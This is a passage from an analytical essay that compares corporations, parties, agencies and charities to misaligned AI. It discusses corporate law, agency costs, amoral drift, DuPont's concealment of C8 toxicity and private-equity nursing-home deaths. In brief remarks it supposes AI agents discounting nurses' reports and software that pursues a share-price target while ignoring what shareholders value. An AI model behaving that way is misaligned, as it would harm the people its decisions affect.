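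Who would then be responsible for the plan? Companies already raise this question even without AI. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the company running the ferry had been sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Philosophers call this shortfall a responsibility gap.

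List argues that the company isn't responsible merely because nobody else is. When pedestrians cause a stampede through an unforeseeable accident, there may be nobody to blame. He holds an organization responsible only if it can make moral judgments and be guided by them, has access to the information it needs, and controls what it does. Even when an organization is responsible, its members remain answerable for decisions they carried out or approved and for procedures they designed.

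List thinks some companies meet the first condition. They have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge them with moral reasons and expect reasons in return. He sees no obstacle in principle to AI systems doing the same. Engineers could program moral rules into a system, which would make it easier to check in advance, but philosophers have never managed to write such rules down completely. Engineers could instead train the system on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgment better but makes it harder to know what the system will do in a new case. List proposes that regulators allow powerful organizations to operate where the stakes are high only if those organizations are fit to be held responsible. He would require the same of autonomous AI systems, unless a legal representative takes responsibility for them.

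AI has advanced so much since List wrote that language models can now discuss the ethics of a decision at length. That meets only half of his condition, because the judgment must also guide what the system does. Companies can fall short in the same way, since an ethics committee may write excellent reports that never change a decision. We can check whether a committee influences decisions by looking for cases in which the company followed its advice even though doing so cost money.

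### Could an agent without feelings care about anyone?

List thinks it very unlikely that any existing company is conscious. He relies on neuroscience that links consciousness to highly integrated information processing, with massive internal feedback like that in the mammalian cortex. Employees exchanging emails have nothing close to that integration or feedback. He draws mainly on one of several theories of consciousness, but he believes others would support a similar conclusion.

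List infers that companies have no moral importance of their own. The law can still give them rights where this serves people or other creatures who do matter. A university, for instance, needs the right to own buildings and sign contracts. On this view, closing a university might wrong its students and staff, but not the university itself. Because List thinks being an agent is not enough to earn moral concern, he can also answer critics who say that if companies were really agents, we would absurdly have to care about them as we care about people.

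An agent might show moral concern for others even if nobody owes it any. Kendy Hess, a philosopher who works on corporate agency, argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) that a company can meet even the demanding moral standards of Immanuel Kant without being conscious. She argues that it can act on principles that everyone could follow, adopt those principles for itself, and act out of respect for them. It can also treat people as ends in themselves, never merely as tools for its own purposes. Where morality calls for empathy, Hess argues that a company can use the information and insight that empathy provides.

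Some philosophers hold that a full moral agent must also be capable of guilt and indignation. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that a company can have its own equivalents of these attitudes, over and above what its employees feel. After a fatal accident, a company might admit fault, compensate the families, change its procedures, and keep to the changes after the publicity died down. We would probably believe that a person who did all this felt guilty, but it is harder to tell with a company, because a lawyer might recommend the same steps to limit the damage.

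A company almost certainly cannot care about people in the sense of feeling concern for them, but that doesn't make it unfriendly. The people who depend on it mostly need it to care in another sense, by giving their interests weight in its decisions and accepting a loss for their sake. In the example of the factory on the river, a company that valued a dollar of the town's losses as highly as a dollar of its own would keep the water clean whether or not anyone at the company felt anything for the townspeople.

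It may make friendliness harder to maintain, though, because feelings can prompt people to notice and act on problems that written principles don't cover. A nurse troubled by a patient's distress may notice a problem that no procedure mentions and insist that someone deal with it. Hospitals get this from their staff without having to design it. List considers the suggestion that groups can respond to moral reasons only because their human members can. He answers that other mechanisms might produce the same ability. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone will build them.

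Organizations that mix people with AI agents could lose some of this concern long before the agents replace all the people. For example, a hospital might keep its nurses but let AI agents decide how many work on each ward. The nurses would still see when patients are neglected, but whether the hospital responds would depend on whether the nurses' reports reach those agents and how much weight the agents give them.

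## What do companies and other organizations pursue?

People who compare companies with misaligned AI often assume that companies maximize shareholder value, which usually means the market value of their shares. This assumption combines a claim about directors' duties with a claim about how companies behave. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders, and many people believe the law requires this. But directors could neglect such a duty, or pursue profit without having one, so how companies behave is a separate question.

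### What the law requires of directors

The economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) is the best-known defense of shareholder primacy, but it is milder than its reputation. It argues that an executive works for a company's owners and should run the business as they wish, which means pursuing profit only because owners generally want it. Friedman expected most owners to want as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom", but he accepted that some people set up a hospital or a school, whose manager should aim to provide its services instead. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's interests require is spending other people's money, which amounts to a tax that nobody voted for. He had no objection to a sole owner doing the same thing at his own expense.

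The classic legal case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to employ more people and make cars cheaper. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company and had begun to build their own cars, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists mainly to make profits for its stockholders, and it ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Ford build an enormous new plant, because judges are not business experts. This restraint is an example of the business judgment rule, under which courts will not second-guess an informed decision that directors make in good faith and without a personal stake.

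Delaware matters most today because it is the legal home of most large American companies. Its leading case on corporate purpose concerned craigslist, a website for classified advertisements. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. The other two owners, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, feared that after their deaths eBay would buy shares from their heirs and abandon the site's public-service mission for higher profits. They adopted a "poison pill", which makes it prohibitively expensive for anyone to build up a large stake without the board's consent.

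In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck the pill down. It held that directors may promote other interests only if doing so eventually creates value for stockholders. Chancellor William Chandler wrote that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." According to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017), many commentators concluded that maximizing shareholder wealth is the only lawful aim of a for-profit company. But in the same opinion, Chandler said the court would not question directors' rational judgments about how charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular corporate culture would eventually benefit stockholders. A board that wants to be generous therefore has to believe, or at least say, that its generosity will benefit stockholders.

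That is a weak constraint. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, note that courts protect directors from most lawsuits unless they enrich themselves or say outright that they are not maximizing value. Martin Shkreli, whose company Turing raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, said that Delaware law obliged him to maximize shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could have justified keeping the price down by arguing that raising it would ruin the company's reputation, which it did.

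Directors also don't have to maximize their shareholders' total wealth. Suppose an investor owns 1% of every company in the country, and one of those companies can earn an extra $1 billion in a way that costs the others $2 billion. The investor would lose $10 million overall. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 case about Facebook's parent company, Meta, the Delaware court still held that directors owe their duty to the long-term value of their own firm. They need not manage it for the benefit of shareholders' other investments or the wider economy, according to *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024) by Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta's board. So the duty is easy to satisfy, but it does direct attention away from costs to outsiders.

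Recent changes to Delaware law give directors more freedom, mainly in dealing with whoever controls the company. Courts used to examine closely whether a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder was fair. Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, rules out damages and injunctions for most such deals if an informed committee with at least two disinterested directors approves the deal in good faith, or if a majority of the informed, disinterested minority shareholders approves it. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026. Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues describe the case in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*. A shareholder alleged that an energy company had overpaid its majority owner for an asset linked to a wind project in Idaho.

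The 2026 amendments, in force since August, are narrower and deal mostly with voting and dissolution, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware's 2026 Amendments to the DGCL, LLC Act, and LP Act*. None of these changes alters the purpose of an ordinary company. Founders who want a wider purpose can form a public benefit corporation, whose directors never have a "singular obligation to maximize stockholder value" (Ervine, 2026).

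### Managers and coalitions

If the law leaves directors this much room, a company's behavior depends heavily on what the people inside it want. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) analyzes the principal-agent problem between managers and shareholders. A founder who owns all of her company won't spend $1 million of its money on a private jet that is worth $100,000 to her. If she sells 95% of the shares but stays in charge, she bears only $50,000 of the cost, so she gains by buying the jet. In general, a manager who owns a fraction *a* of the company gains from any perk worth more to her than *a* times its cost.

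Jensen and Meckling divided the resulting "agency costs" into what owners spend on watching managers, what managers spend on proving they can be trusted, and the loss that remains. They also noticed that outside investors can anticipate purchases like the jet and will pay less for the founder's shares, so she has a reason to accept auditors and other checks before she sells. Giving managers more shares raises *a*, though bonuses and targets create problems of their own.

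Managers want things besides money and perks. In the eBay opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted an earlier judge's warning that envy, revenge, shame or pride may lead a director astray as easily as greed. A disloyal manager can be better or worse for outsiders than a loyal one. She might clean up the river because she lives beside it, or build an unprofitable second factory on its bank because she likes running a large company.

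Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things and never fully settle their differences. The firm deals with one demand at a time. It might keep production steady this month to satisfy factory staff, then accept awkward custom orders next month to satisfy sales staff, without checking whether the two decisions are consistent. Its goals are targets, such as a market share or level of profit. When the firm meets its targets, it mostly stops looking for improvements, and when it misses one, it looks for a remedy close to the problem. Herbert Simon, an economist who worked with both men, called settling for a good enough result "satisficing".

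Cyert and March tested their approach on a department store. The store normally set a price by dividing the item's cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so something that cost $9 sold for $14.95. Their model predicted 188 of 197 ordinary prices to the penny. It included no estimate of demand, which an economist would need to find the most profitable price. This is good evidence about how the store made decisions, but weaker evidence that it was giving up profit as a result, because a rule of thumb can come close to the best price.

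A company that stops when it has done well enough may be only temporarily safer than one that never stops, because its targets may rise. Cyert and March proposed that a firm's target for next year is a weighted average of this year's target, its actual result and the results of comparable firms. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a firm that aimed for a 10% return, earned 12% and saw its rivals earn 14% will next aim for 11.4%. If a company became much more capable, its targets would rise with its results, so it might be content for only a few years.

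### Competition without a maximizer

The department store may have copied its pricing rule from other stores, and stores with bad rules may have closed. Armen Alchian made this idea into a general theory in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot maximize profit even if it wants to, because it doesn't know which of many possible profits each choice will bring. But firms that lose money eventually disappear, whatever their owners intended, and others imitate the ones that remain. Economists can therefore predict much about an industry without assuming that anyone in it calculates correctly.

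In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. The travelers on the other roads run out of gas, so an observer sees travelers only on the road with gas stations and might think they had planned well.

A critic commenting on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, Benthall's original post, argued that companies are short-lived and their profit per employee falls as they grow, so either they try to maximize profit and do it badly or they lack even that purpose. In either case, he asked, why regard them as powerful? Alchian would answer that an industry can move towards profit even when its members pursue it badly or not at all. Profit per employee may also fall in a company that is good at maximizing total profit, because such a company should keep hiring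 as long as each new employee adds to the total, even if that lowers the average.

This kind of selection has limits. To survive, a firm only needs to make a profit and keep up with its actual rivals, which may perform far below what is possible. Selection can also be slow. Suppose ruthless firms produce 10% of an industry's output and grow by 5% a year, while considerate firms grow by 3%. The ruthless firms would need about 114 years to reach half of the industry's output. If they grew by 20% and the others by 5%, they would need about 16 years. Selection also favors whatever is profitable, and customers and governments can change what is profitable. For example, a large enough fine for dumping waste would make polluting firms shrink.

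Selection can explain what organizations pursue only when they have rivals, which is its most important limit when applied to a superintelligent organization. An organization that had outgrown all its competitors could waste huge amounts of money and survive, so what competition rewards would be a poor guide to its behavior.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales describe another way a company can come to act as if only money mattered. In their account, shareholders are ordinary people who may buy electric cars or free-range chicken and would accept lower profits to avoid harming others. The paper's main assumption is that people feel responsible for decisions they make themselves but not for harm they fail to prevent. So shareholders will vote against pollution if asked, but will pay full price for shares in a company that already pollutes.

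Suppose a company can make a profit of $100 a share with a clean technology, or $150 with a dirty one that does $60 of damage to other people. Each shareholder gives a dollar of that damage a weight of *w*, as in the example of the factory and the river. A shareholder will vote for the clean technology if 100 is greater than 150 − 60*w*, which means *w* is above 5/6. Assume most shareholders care this much, so everyone expects the company to stay clean and its shares trade at $100.

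A buyer who cares only about money now offers $120 for every share. He announces that if he gains control, he will switch to the dirty technology and force any remaining shareholders to sell for $110. No small shareholder's decision is likely to determine the outcome, so each feels almost no responsibility for it and compares only the two prices.

| The shareholder's choice | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
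|---|---|---|
| Sell to the buyer | $120, and can buy the share back for $100 | $120 |
| Keep the share | A share worth $100 | $110 |

Selling is better in both cases, so everyone sells. The buyer makes $30 a share, the old shareholders make $20, and other people suffer $60 of damage. A majority would have voted against this result.

Someone who wanted to buy a dirty company and clean it up would have to pay $150 for a share that would then be worth $100. Each shareholder who wants the cleanup would prefer that somebody else take the loss. Takeovers can therefore turn clean companies into dirty ones but not the other way round, which Hart and Zingales call an "amoral drift".

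Hart and Zingales also considered two other ways people might feel responsible. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, would feel guilty about pollution they could have stopped. In the paper's model this guilt is proportional to the shares they already own, so only someone who owned more than five-sixths of the company would pay to clean it up. Followers of Kant's categorical imperative act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. They would refuse to sell if *w* was above 5/6, even at $150, and the bid would fail. Hart and Zingales note that such people would also never sell an overpriced used car, and that much of economics would be wrong about them.

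The paper concedes that the drift in this pure form belongs mostly to the past. Delaware courts have made it difficult to pay reluctant shareholders much less than the others. Poison pills now in effect force a hostile buyer to win a shareholder vote, in which people who care about pollution can say no. This puts the craigslist case in an odd light, since the device that Hart and Zingales credit with protecting clean companies is the one the court struck down when its users openly wanted to protect a public-service mission. (The two men already had a majority, however, so they did not need it to defeat a bid during their lifetimes.)

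A milder drift may continue because company managers believe, wrongly according to the paper, that they have a legal duty to maximize market value. Fund managers often believe they owe savers the same duty. When Friedman wrote, households held 80% of American public shares directly, but by 2017 they held 27% and institutions held 60%. A fund might therefore vote for the dirty technology even though most of its savers would have voted against it. Securities regulators also long made it hard for shareholders to raise moral questions. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses.

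Some shareholders have pushed in the other direction. Hart and Zingales report in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders' engagement on environmental and social issues has increased dramatically, sometimes in favor of actions that may reduce market value. This is hard to explain if shareholders want only money. It also suggests that the drift depends on voting rules and beliefs about duty, which people can change.

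In one case the paper gives, tougher competition makes shareholders more willing to vote for clean production. Suppose a factory makes ten units, at a cost of $6 each with the dirty technology or $10 with the clean one, and the dirty technology does $50 of damage. If units sell for $15, going clean reduces the profit from $90 to $50, and shareholders vote for it if *w* is above 0.8. If the price falls to $8, clean production would lose money, so voting for it means closing the factory. That sacrifices only the $20 profit from dirty production, so a *w* above 0.4 is enough. But by Alchian's argument, after these shareholders closed their factory, the factories that remained would be those whose owners cared less.

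A participant in the discussion of Benthall's post made a similar point about shareholders. Most of them value things other than dollars, such as the natural environment, and an AI built to pursue a company's official goal might not take that into account. He added that if value meant a number of dollars, hyperinflation would be an excellent way to increase it. If all prices rose a thousandfold, a company worth $1 billion might be worth $1 trillion but could buy no more than before. No sane board would want this, because directors know what shareholders want money for. Human managers also know this without being told, but a company that let software make its decisions, with the share price as the target, would have to make sure the software took it into account.

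### Organizations without owners

Parties, state agencies and charities have no shareholders, but they also drift from their purposes. In *Political Parties* (1911), the German-born sociologist Robert Michels studied socialist parties, above all Germany's Social Democrats. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot settle everything at meetings, so it hires full-time officials. These officials know far more about the party's affairs than ordinary members do, and they control its newspapers and money. Many are former workers who would have to go back to the factory if they lost their posts. They become cautious, because a reckless campaign could lead the government to ban the party, and a party that began by seeking revolution ends up mainly protecting itself.

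Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy, but "iron law" is too strong. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two organized parties competed for office and often unseated each other. Friedman also thought members tightly control their leaders. He wrote that union officials who held down wages for the public good would face unofficial strikes and strong rivals for their jobs. Members probably control what they can easily see, such as their pay, while officials have more freedom over strategy and finances.

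An organization can stop serving its purpose even when its officials aren't selfish. Robert Merton, another sociologist, explained why in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A large agency needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and promotes those who do. Over time they come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even when doing so defeats the rules' purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, who had piloted Admiral Byrd's plane over the South Pole. Officials ruled that Balchen could not become an American citizen because he had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence by going to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

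Merton called this the displacement of goals. It goes beyond instrumental convergence because the means replaces the final goal instead of serving it. An agency that came to value its budget or procedures as ends in themselves would not become more useful to the public by getting better at pursuing them.

How a state behaves depends largely on whose support its rulers need. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed this idea in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If he depends on 1,000 officers and officials, he can give each of them $1 million. If he depends on ten million voters, he can give each of them only $100, and he will probably win more support by building roads and clinics that they can all use. Equally selfish rulers may therefore govern well or badly, depending on how many people's support they need. Either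 way, they gain little by helping people whose support they don't need, including foreigners, so a state that serves its own citizens well may still be dangerous to its neighbors.

Charities face a different problem, because the people who pay for their work are rarely the ones who receive it. A customer who buys bad bread can switch to another baker, but a villager whose charity-built well breaks cannot move the donation to another charity. The donor can give to a different charity next time, but may never hear that the well broke. Donations therefore reward a charity for convincing its donors, which is a good proxy for helping people only if the donors can check the results.

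Success can also leave a charity without a purpose. The American foundation now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio, and Jonas Salk's vaccine largely ended the need for that work in the 1950s. Instead of closing, the foundation turned to birth defects. Its desire to survive did good in this case, because it kept many volunteers working on a serious problem.

An endowed foundation doesn't even need donors. Its founder can appoint a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors, and Hart and Zingales think this usually preserves the founder's wishes, with exceptions such as the Ford Foundation. They doubt it would work as well for companies, because a board that nobody can remove may keep incompetent managers. Foundations can survive incompetent management because they face little outside pressure to be efficient. This lack of pressure also means that few people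 can make the board give up a founder's foolish or harmful purpose.

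## When does the pursuit of profit harm people?

Companies have less freedom than endowed foundations because most have to sell something to survive. A baker who cares only about money still has to bake bread that people want, at a price they will pay. This dependence on customers is the best reason to expect an organization with selfish goals to be useful to others, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when it holds.

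### The case for profit

Suppose a loaf costs $2 to make, including a normal return for the baker, and a customer would pay up to $5 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain $3. If the town has many bakers, competition pushes the price down towards $2 and customers keep almost all of the gain. Everyone willing to pay more than $2 will get a loaf, though no baker has to know or care how much anyone values bread.

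In 1951 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu separately proved a general form of this argument, which economists call the first theorem of welfare economics. Competitive markets produce an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, if roughly three conditions hold:

- no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices;
- everyone knows what they are buying and selling;
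- everything people care about has a price, so that no trade imposes costs on outsiders.

Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had kept only 2.2% of the surplus from innovation since the Second World War, according to *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek. The surplus is roughly an innovation's value to society minus the cost of producing it. Most of the rest goes to customers, because rivals copy a successful product and its price falls. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, suggests that the dot-com bubble may have grown partly because investors overestimated how much of this value companies could keep.

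Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence that profit-seeking companies have benefited people on the whole, but it is an average and does not subtract harm to people outside the market. It also implies that companies will neglect some valuable research, because a company that expects to keep $2.20 of every $100 in value it creates will not spend $3 on research that would create $100 in value.

### Where the conditions fail

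Externalities distort prices. The factory on the river can leave the town's losses out of its price, so customers buy more of its product than they would if they paid the full cost.

Hidden information can similarly harm the customers themselves. Suppose a safer version of a toy costs $1 more to make and parents would pay $5 more for it, but they can't tell the two versions apart. A manufacturer that spends the extra dollar can't charge for it and loses sales to one that doesn't. Warranties and a good reputation help when buyers soon discover a defect, but much less when a product causes cancer twenty years later.

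A company with market power can gain by selling less. Imagine that a company with a patent can make a course of medicine for $10. A hundred patients would pay $100 each, and another hundred could pay only $40. At a price of $40 the company earns $6,000, and at $100 it earns $9,000. It therefore charges $100, and a hundred people go without a medicine that they would have bought at four times its cost. (The company might never have developed the medicine without the patent, so this loss is not always avoidable.)

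Even a perfectly competitive market may do nothing for people who have no money. If one household offers $50 for water to fill its swimming pool and another can offer only $5 for water to drink, the water goes to the pool. Economists call this efficient because helping the thirsty household would make the other one worse off. A government can redistribute wealth and then let markets allocate goods, but a company that seeks only profit has no reason to wait for the redistribution.

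People who are not yet born can't bid at all. A landowner may look after a forest because a future buyer will pay for it, but nobody can buy clean groundwater on behalf of everyone who will need it in 2150. Companies also discount distant costs. At 5% interest, a company certain to face a $1 billion bill in a hundred years would need to set aside only $7.6 million today.

Economists disagree about how much these failures matter in practice. In a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, 47% said that maximizing profit does not create significant externalities, while 30% said that it does (Shapira and Zingales 2026, *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*). Many of the 47% presumably think that courts, regulators and the fear of a bad reputation make most harmful acts unprofitable.

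### When a harmful act pays

Let *c* be what a company would pay to prevent some harm, *D* the damage if it doesn't, *p* the chance it gets caught, and *F* the penalty it would then pay. A company that cares only about money compares *c* with the expected penalty, *pF*, and gains by doing harm when *pF* is less than *c*. Society loses from this when *c* is less than *D*, because prevention would have cost less than the damage.

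Suppose a company gains *c* = $10 million by doing *D* = $100 million of damage, and has a *p* = 5% chance of paying a penalty of *F* = $150 million. The expected penalty is $7.5 million, so the company makes $2.5 million on average, while society as a whole loses $90 million, even though the penalty is 50% larger than the damage. The harm would become unprofitable if *p* rose above *c*/*F*, or about 6.7%, or if *F* rose above *c*/*p*, or $200 million.

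This way of thinking about penalties goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who applied it to crime in 1968. In principle, a large enough fine can make up for poor detection, provided the company can pay it and does not respond by hiding more. In this example, the fine would have to be *D*/*p*, or $2 billion, for the expected penalty to equal the damage, and a company worth $500 million cannot pay that. A larger fine also gives the company more reason to hide what it does. If the government doubled the fine to $300 million and the company responded by halving the chance of detection, the expected penalty would still be $7.5 million.

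Delay weakens penalties too, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. At 10% interest, a $150 million fine due in 20 years is worth about $22 million today. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to $1.1 million.

The rule describes a company that is indifferent to other people's losses. If the company instead gives each dollar of those losses a weight of *w*, as in the river example, it does harm only when *pF* + *wD* is less than *c*. With the original figures, any *w* above 0.025 would prevent the harm. When the damage is far larger than the cost of preventing it, a company needs to care only slightly about its victims to behave well.

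### DuPont and C8

From 1951 to 2013 the chemical company DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 its scientists knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. They had monitored the babies of seven women who worked with it, and two of the babies had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. That year employees quietly collected samples of local tap water, which contained C8.

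In May 1984, DuPont executives met to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it but cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the company's medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They carried on as before, and DuPont more than doubled production. Shapira and Zingales reconstructed the costs and benefits from internal documents that came out in later lawsuits.

According to a memo about the meeting, an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which comes to $18.8 million in 1984 money. Shapira and Zingales estimated the damage at $369 million. They deliberately kept this figure low by counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed area, valuing a life at $3.6 million and leaving out damage to the environment. Preventing even a tenth of that damage would have justified the cost of the incinerator.

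DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical monitoring, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. Discounted to 1984 at that year's interest rate of 9.8%, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than 5 cents, and the total was worth about $100 million.

| | Worked example | DuPont in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preventing harm (*c*) | $10 million | $18.8 million |
| Damage (*D*) | $100 million | $369 million or more |
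| Penalty (*F*) | $150 million | about $100 million |
| Harm pays if the chance of detection is below | 6.7% | 19% |

On these figures, executives could expect polluting to make money for shareholders if they thought the chance of having to pay was below 19%. Even slight concern for the neighbors would have changed the decision. If the incinerator had prevented all the damage, a *w* of about 0.05 would have justified building it even with no chance of detection. Directors' duties to shareholders would hardly have prevented this, since courts rarely second-guess such decisions.

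Shapira and Zingales estimate that using C8 was worth about $1.1 billion in profits to DuPont, but they count no benefit to Teflon's customers, so the total benefit was probably much larger. If DuPont kept only Nordhaus's 2.2% of the value, the total was about $50 billion. This is a strong argument against giving up Teflon, but not against building the incinerator, since DuPont could then have kept making Teflon.

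Nobody knows what chance of detection the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it must have been below 19%, partly because chemical companies often got away with hiding risks. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties for late reports and received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

They also argue that DuPont paid as much as it did only because of four unlikely events. A farming family whose cattle had died used a family connection to find a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for. DuPont's own lawyer had written candid emails without realizing that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a poison claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. The lawyers used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to take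 part in a health study, which led an independent panel to link C8 to six diseases. If each event had a 50% chance, all four would happen only 6.25% of the time.

The amnesty is the better evidence. Almost any route to discovery looks unlikely in hindsight, and DuPont's secret might have come out some other way. Some of the four events also increased the size of the penalty more than the chance of detection. The calculation also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. If executives had expected that damage to cost another $50 million in 1984 dollars, the threshold would have been 12.5% instead of 19%.

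The documents do not prove that anyone deliberately chose to poison people for profit. The 1984 memo, which omitted important findings, recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of C8 was not a health hazard. But DuPont avoided learning more. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued."

DuPont also worked to keep *p* low. It numbered the copies of one memo about C8 and had recipients return them for shredding, and a company lawyer taught staff how to avoid leaving a paper trail. When C8 levels near the plant exceeded the company's own limit of 1 part per billion, DuPont adopted a limit of 150 parts per billion. A more intelligent organization might be better at hiding harm, though its regulators might also be better at detecting it.

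The people in charge had little to fear personally. By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no sign that the story damaged the reputations of the others.

We can't tell from a single case how often companies behave like this, and Shapira and Zingales don't claim that we can. They chose DuPont because it had a good reputation to protect, which made it one of the companies least likely to do serious harm.

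### Stronger incentives in nursing homes

A larger study tested what happens when an organization's profit incentive becomes stronger. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms acquired in 128 deals. A private equity firm typically buys a company with a lot of borrowed money, tries to make it more valuable and sells it within three to seven years. The firm's managers usually keep 20% of the profits. Gupta and colleagues compared these homes only with other for-profit homes, so the two groups differ in how strong their profit incentive is.

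Nursing home care mostly lacks the conditions for an efficient market. Patients are often frail, tend to choose the nearest home and find it hard to judge the quality of care. The government provides about 75% of an average home's revenue, at a daily rate that doesn't depend on quality. Earlier research found that published quality ratings have little or no effect on which homes people choose.

Gupta and colleagues studied 4.2 million Medicare patients who came to nursing homes for short stays, usually after hospital treatment. About one in six died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving. The death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, after private equity bought a home, compared with homes it did not buy. This probably understates the harm, because homes took in healthier patients after a purchase.

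To correct for this, the researchers used patients' addresses to measure how much closer each patient lived to a private equity home than to any other home. Among the half who lived relatively close to a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of the other half. The two halves were otherwise very similar, so a difference in their death rates would probably come from the homes. For instance, if going to a private equity home raised a patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points, the death rates of the two halves should differ by about 0.4 points, which is 20% of 2.

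Using a more elaborate version of this method, Gupta and colleagues estimated that private equity ownership raised the death rate by about 2 percentage points, or 11%. This implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated a 10% increase and 20,150 deaths, so both sets of figures are in circulation.

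After a purchase, homes cut the hours of front-line nursing staff by about 3%, while their interest payments more than tripled. But the staffing cuts alone would be expected to raise the death rate by only about 0.25 points, an eighth of the estimated effect. Other changes must account for the rest. For example, the homes followed care standards less closely and kept some low-risk patients longer, which brought in more Medicare money.

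Most of the estimated effect therefore depends on the distance method, which assumes that where patients live affects their survival only through the nursing home they choose. Nobody can fully test that assumption, but the death rate did not rise comparably before the purchases. The effect also varied, and some patients may have done slightly better in private equity homes. Gupta and colleagues add that their method does not fully account for how private equity firms choose which homes to buy, and that banning such purchases might discourage people from opening new homes.

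Other studies have found mixed results. Braun, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes*, studied long-stay residents, including 9,632 in homes that private equity firms had bought. HealthExec reported that residents of those homes had more emergency visits and hospital stays but were no more likely to have pressure ulcers or severe pain. A study that Gupta and colleagues cite found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes had many competitors and reduced it where they had few, which is roughly what the theory of competitive markets would predict.

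La Forgia and McDevitt (2025), in *How Should We Assess Quality of Health Care Services*, accept that private equity seems bad for nursing homes on some measures but warn against generalizing. In a review they cite, eight studies examined patients' health, and only the three on nursing homes found harm. They criticize in most detail a hospital study that reported a 25% rise in complications such as falls and infections after private equity firms took over. The rate of falls and other injuries stayed at 6.8 per 10,000 hospital stays in those hospitals, while it fell from 8.7 to 6.9 in the others. La Forgia and McDevitt object that the study treated this lack of improvement as a decline in quality. Both disclose ties to private equity, through funding for joint projects or other relationships.

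Bruch, Kannan and Song, who wrote the hospital study, argue in *Response to "How Should We Assess Quality of Health Care Services"* (2025) that hospitals in general were becoming safer, so one that did not improve had fallen behind. This comparison is a reasonable way to measure the effect of a purchase, but hospitals that started with fewer falls had less room to improve, so it may exaggerate the harm.

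More recent results also differ by setting. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary care practices, and a modest drop in emergency visits. Harvard Medical School described a study of 49 hospitals that found emergency room deaths rose after private equity firms took over, probably because of staffing cuts. Stronger profit incentives evidently do not harm patients everywhere. The evidence of harm is strongest in nursing homes, where patients are least able to protect themselves.

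### Aligned with whom?

The nursing homes may have served their new owners very well. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. The paper is mainly about AI, but its definition of an agent includes organizations.

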